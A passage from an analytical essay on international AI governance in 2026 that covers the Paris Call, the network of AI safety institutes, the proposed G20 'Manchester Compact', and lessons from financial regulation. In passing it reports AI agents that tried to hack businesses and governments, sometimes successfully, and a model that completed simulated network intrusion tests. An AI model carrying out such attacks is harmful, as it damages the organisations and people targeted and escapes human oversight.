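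The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion along with about fifty others, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, questioned how effective the commitments could be without the two leading countries, and noted that nobody had explained how to enforce them. Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments, so they had not always objected to promises of this kind.

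Only two of the Network's ten members, Canada and France, were on the first list, and Japan and Britain brought the number to four. The list of 10 November did not include Singapore, which helped lead all three of the Network's joint tests, or the European Union, whose AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any member. Some governments may have needed more time. But if the signatories want to build their framework on the Network, they will need help from members that have not agreed to the plan.

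### From Davos to Manchester

The diplomacy behind the Paris Call had been building for most of the year. In January, Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and a former chair of the FSB, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that great powers were using economic ties as weapons and that middle powers had to act together. He argued that a middle power that negotiates alone with a dominant one does so from weakness. He favoured different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant computing companies. In April, the British technology secretary also spoke of working with other middle powers.

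These governments did not act together at first. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but France was not among them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France had its own declaration. The Paris signatories cite a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which is probably the September text.

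Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, argued that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. Britain had two advantages, its AI Security Institute and its 2027 G20 presidency, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, mentioned both during Macron's meeting. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), he described the expertise the institute could offer and said Britain would try to advance work on international AI standards.

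He made a more definite proposal on 30 November. The institute had written to him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. How far the process would go was "highly uncertain", according to the passage that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee and that Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, reproduced. Burnham said that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists four aims:

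- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to the companies.

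A British institute will therefore have a draft ready before the large states have agreed on one, which Büthe and Mattli would consider a good position. Using the draft in the G20 will be hard because members decide by consensus, and both the United States and China belong. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs the support of both. In October the White House was opposing global governance of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable as further difficulties.

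Its headline refers to a "coalition of the willing", which would be the obvious alternative: Britain could agree on stricter terms with governments that already want them. But such a group might include neither of the countries where most of the leading developers are based. A text that all G20 members accept, on the other hand, could be so loose that nobody has to change anything, which Drezner would call a sham standard.

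### Can middle powers steer frontier development?

Some writers think middle powers should give up on this kind of diplomacy. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that AI safety advocates in these countries have misjudged their influence. The advocates hope to use domestic laws, lobbying and treaties to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI. Leicht thinks this strategy was always doubtful and is now untenable.

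Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act. A company that wants to sell in Europe may have to change how it develops a model, because building a separate one for Europe makes no sense. Leicht accepts that the Act's provisions on general-purpose models are among its better parts. But he doubts that the EU can enforce them once they become a real burden, since a developer can then ask the US government for help. If a market as large as the EU cannot resist American pressure, Canada or Norway has much less chance of doing so.

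He also thinks earlier attempts at foreign regulation sometimes worked because such rules spread best when few people are paying attention. Mid-level officials agree on the substance, companies set up departments to comply, and by the time politicians notice, the rule is hard to remove. He regards the EU's privacy law as perhaps the best example of this method succeeding. AI now gets too much political attention for the method to work again, and the US administration watches closely for foreign rules that affect American technology companies.

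Leicht adds that trying does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety measures as European-style regulation, and governments elsewhere see the advocates as people who would spend scarce national influence on a global cause. He wants them to work on what advanced AI will do to their own countries:

- Criminals may use AI against rich populations whose governments are slow to build defences.
- Income may move from local workers to American companies that a middle power cannot easily tax.
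- Uneven access to new technology may start or worsen conflicts.

A country that handled these problems well might become strong enough to influence AI development later.

In September, the White House kept new models from the British institute for seventeen days. This supports Leicht's argument, because one request from Washington was enough to interrupt the access of the best-connected institute in any middle power. The repairs to GPT-5 are only weak evidence against it, because OpenAI wanted working safeguards anyway. His argument is strongest when the company or its government opposes the change, and applies less to technical help that they welcome.

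A better reply is that preparing for AI also requires knowledge of frontier models. A government cannot protect its hospitals from a new kind of attack if it does not know that a model can carry one out. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, most governments could not test it. A country that followed Leicht's advice would still need skilled evaluators and early access to models. It would use them mainly to gain time to fix its own systems, and much less to change how the developer builds its next model. Companies have less reason to refuse this smaller request.

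Others think that middle powers can achieve more if they combine. Brookings argued for collective agency in September 2026. Chatham House had drawn a similar conclusion in June from earlier cyber crises, in which middle powers did better when they worked together. If ten countries each provide 3 percent of a developer's revenue, one country that makes early access a condition of sale puts only 3 percent at risk, and the company may decide to leave that market. If all ten make the same demand, they put 30 percent at risk. But the company can offer early access to whichever country drops the demand first, so each has a reason to drop it. If the ten stay united, their combined market influences the company more than their specialists do.

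Some middle powers also control things that AI developers need. The Netherlands and Japan, which both signed the Paris Call, make equipment that advanced chip factories cannot easily replace. The declaration does not mention chips. Leicht agrees that countries in this position have leverage but thinks that using it to stop AI development would be economic suicide. He is equally sceptical of a paper by two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, in which middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He praises its honesty about what it would take to force the United States to change course, but thinks that the countries involved would have no way back if the threat failed, and that any country that deserted the others would gain a lot.

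Technical standards are a less confrontational way to seek influence. In a 2024 paper, Kristina Fort argued that AI safety institutes suit this work because they combine technical staff with official status and contacts across their national AI sectors. She proposed three routes, which institutes can follow at the same time:

- work among the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration of May 2024,
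- work between the United States, with other Seoul signatories, and China,
- a process open to all countries.

The Network has gone furthest along the first route, using an American draft as its main source. The second route depends on two governments that are now rivals in AI, and it gives middle powers the smallest role. The third would reach the most countries, but agreement among so many usually takes years. Fort responds to such objections that the routes support each other, because the institutes take part in all of them and can keep the results consistent. The Paris Call does not fit neatly into any of the three, because companies signed it alongside governments, and the United States and China did not sign.

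### Waiting for a crisis

The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that a crisis could lead to the global coordination that ordinary diplomacy has not produced. Financial history offers some support for this. Central bankers created the Basel Committee within months of the Herstatt failure, and governments founded the FSB and agreed on Basel III after the 2008 crisis.

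But a crisis can also drive governments apart, as happened when the joint rescue of Fortis collapsed. A country that suffers an AI-enabled attack may keep what it knows to itself, or block foreign models instead of negotiating about them.

The incidents of 2026 are a limited test of whether a shock can produce binding rules. Scott links the growing concern among political and industry leaders to AI agents that tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. These incidents probably helped bring about the Paris Call, but they did not lead to binding rules or an American signature. Either they were too small to be a crisis in Wilkinson and colleagues' sense, or a shock alone is not enough to produce them.

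Waiting for a crisis is also unsafe because countries might not recover from it, which is a serious possibility if the danger is a loss of control over AI. Wilkinson and colleagues do not recommend waiting, however, and their longest chapter is about how to prepare. Preparation matters because governments in a hurry tend to adopt what is already available. After 2008, the FSB could build on resolution laws and a winding-up plan that American and British officials already had. Evaluation methods, incident categories and contact lists would be useful in the same way after an AI disaster, even if no large state wants to adopt them today.

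### Copying financial regulation

Finance is a natural model for AI because both industries have a few large firms that operate worldwide and can harm people far from their headquarters. In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the FSB, in which national authorities would work together to limit the dangers of AI. In an April 2024 speech on AI in banking, Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, presented the Committee's experience as an example for international cooperation on AI.

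In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international AI body that drew on the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force assesses whole countries and publicly lists those with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business with them as risky. The proposed body would similarly certify countries that regulate their AI developers properly. Other countries could refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, so the standard would carry a penalty even though the body itself could not punish anyone.

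The penalty works only if importing countries are willing to apply it. Refusing AI products from a small country would do them little harm, but refusing products from the United States would cut a middle power's companies and public services off from many of the best models and could bring retaliation. Publicity is also weak against powerful countries in finance, where large FSB members have delayed or weakened standards with little consequence.

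Proposals of this kind also tend to overlook the legal powers that bank supervisors already had. A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor can inspect its books, limit its business or close it. The Basel Committee could therefore start with rules for firms that its members already controlled. Most AI institutes would first have to get such powers from parliaments that may not want to drive developers away.

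Bank supervisors also had a ratio that, though partly arbitrary at 8 percent, could be calculated from a bank's accounts in Tokyo or Zurich alike. AI has no equivalent figure that combines a model's ability to hack, deceive or help with weapons into one requirement. Even a score for answering questions about a text varied by almost ten points among three institutes in the Network's pilot.

The Basel Committee was slow too, taking more than a decade to agree on its first capital standard. The British institute's cyber tests became outdated much faster. Mythos failed the second of the institute's two simulated networks, then completed it within weeks. A rule that names a particular test could be obsolete before countries write it into law.

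A new board modelled on the financial bodies would also inherit their dependence on the regulated firms. Large banks persuaded the Basel Committee to let them use their own risk models in Basel II, largely because supervisors had nothing as good. AI developers have an even greater advantage, since only they can see how they train a model and what it does before release. If the board accepted developers' own evaluations as proof of safety, it could repeat this mistake with firms it understands less well.

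Supporters of a new board can answer that the FSB has been useful without binding powers. A secretariat as small as the FSB's could collect reports of AI incidents and check whether companies had kept their Paris promises, and it would need no treaty. The Basel Committee did similar work in its first decade, when its members mostly exchanged information, but those members could examine banks in their own countries without the banks' consent.
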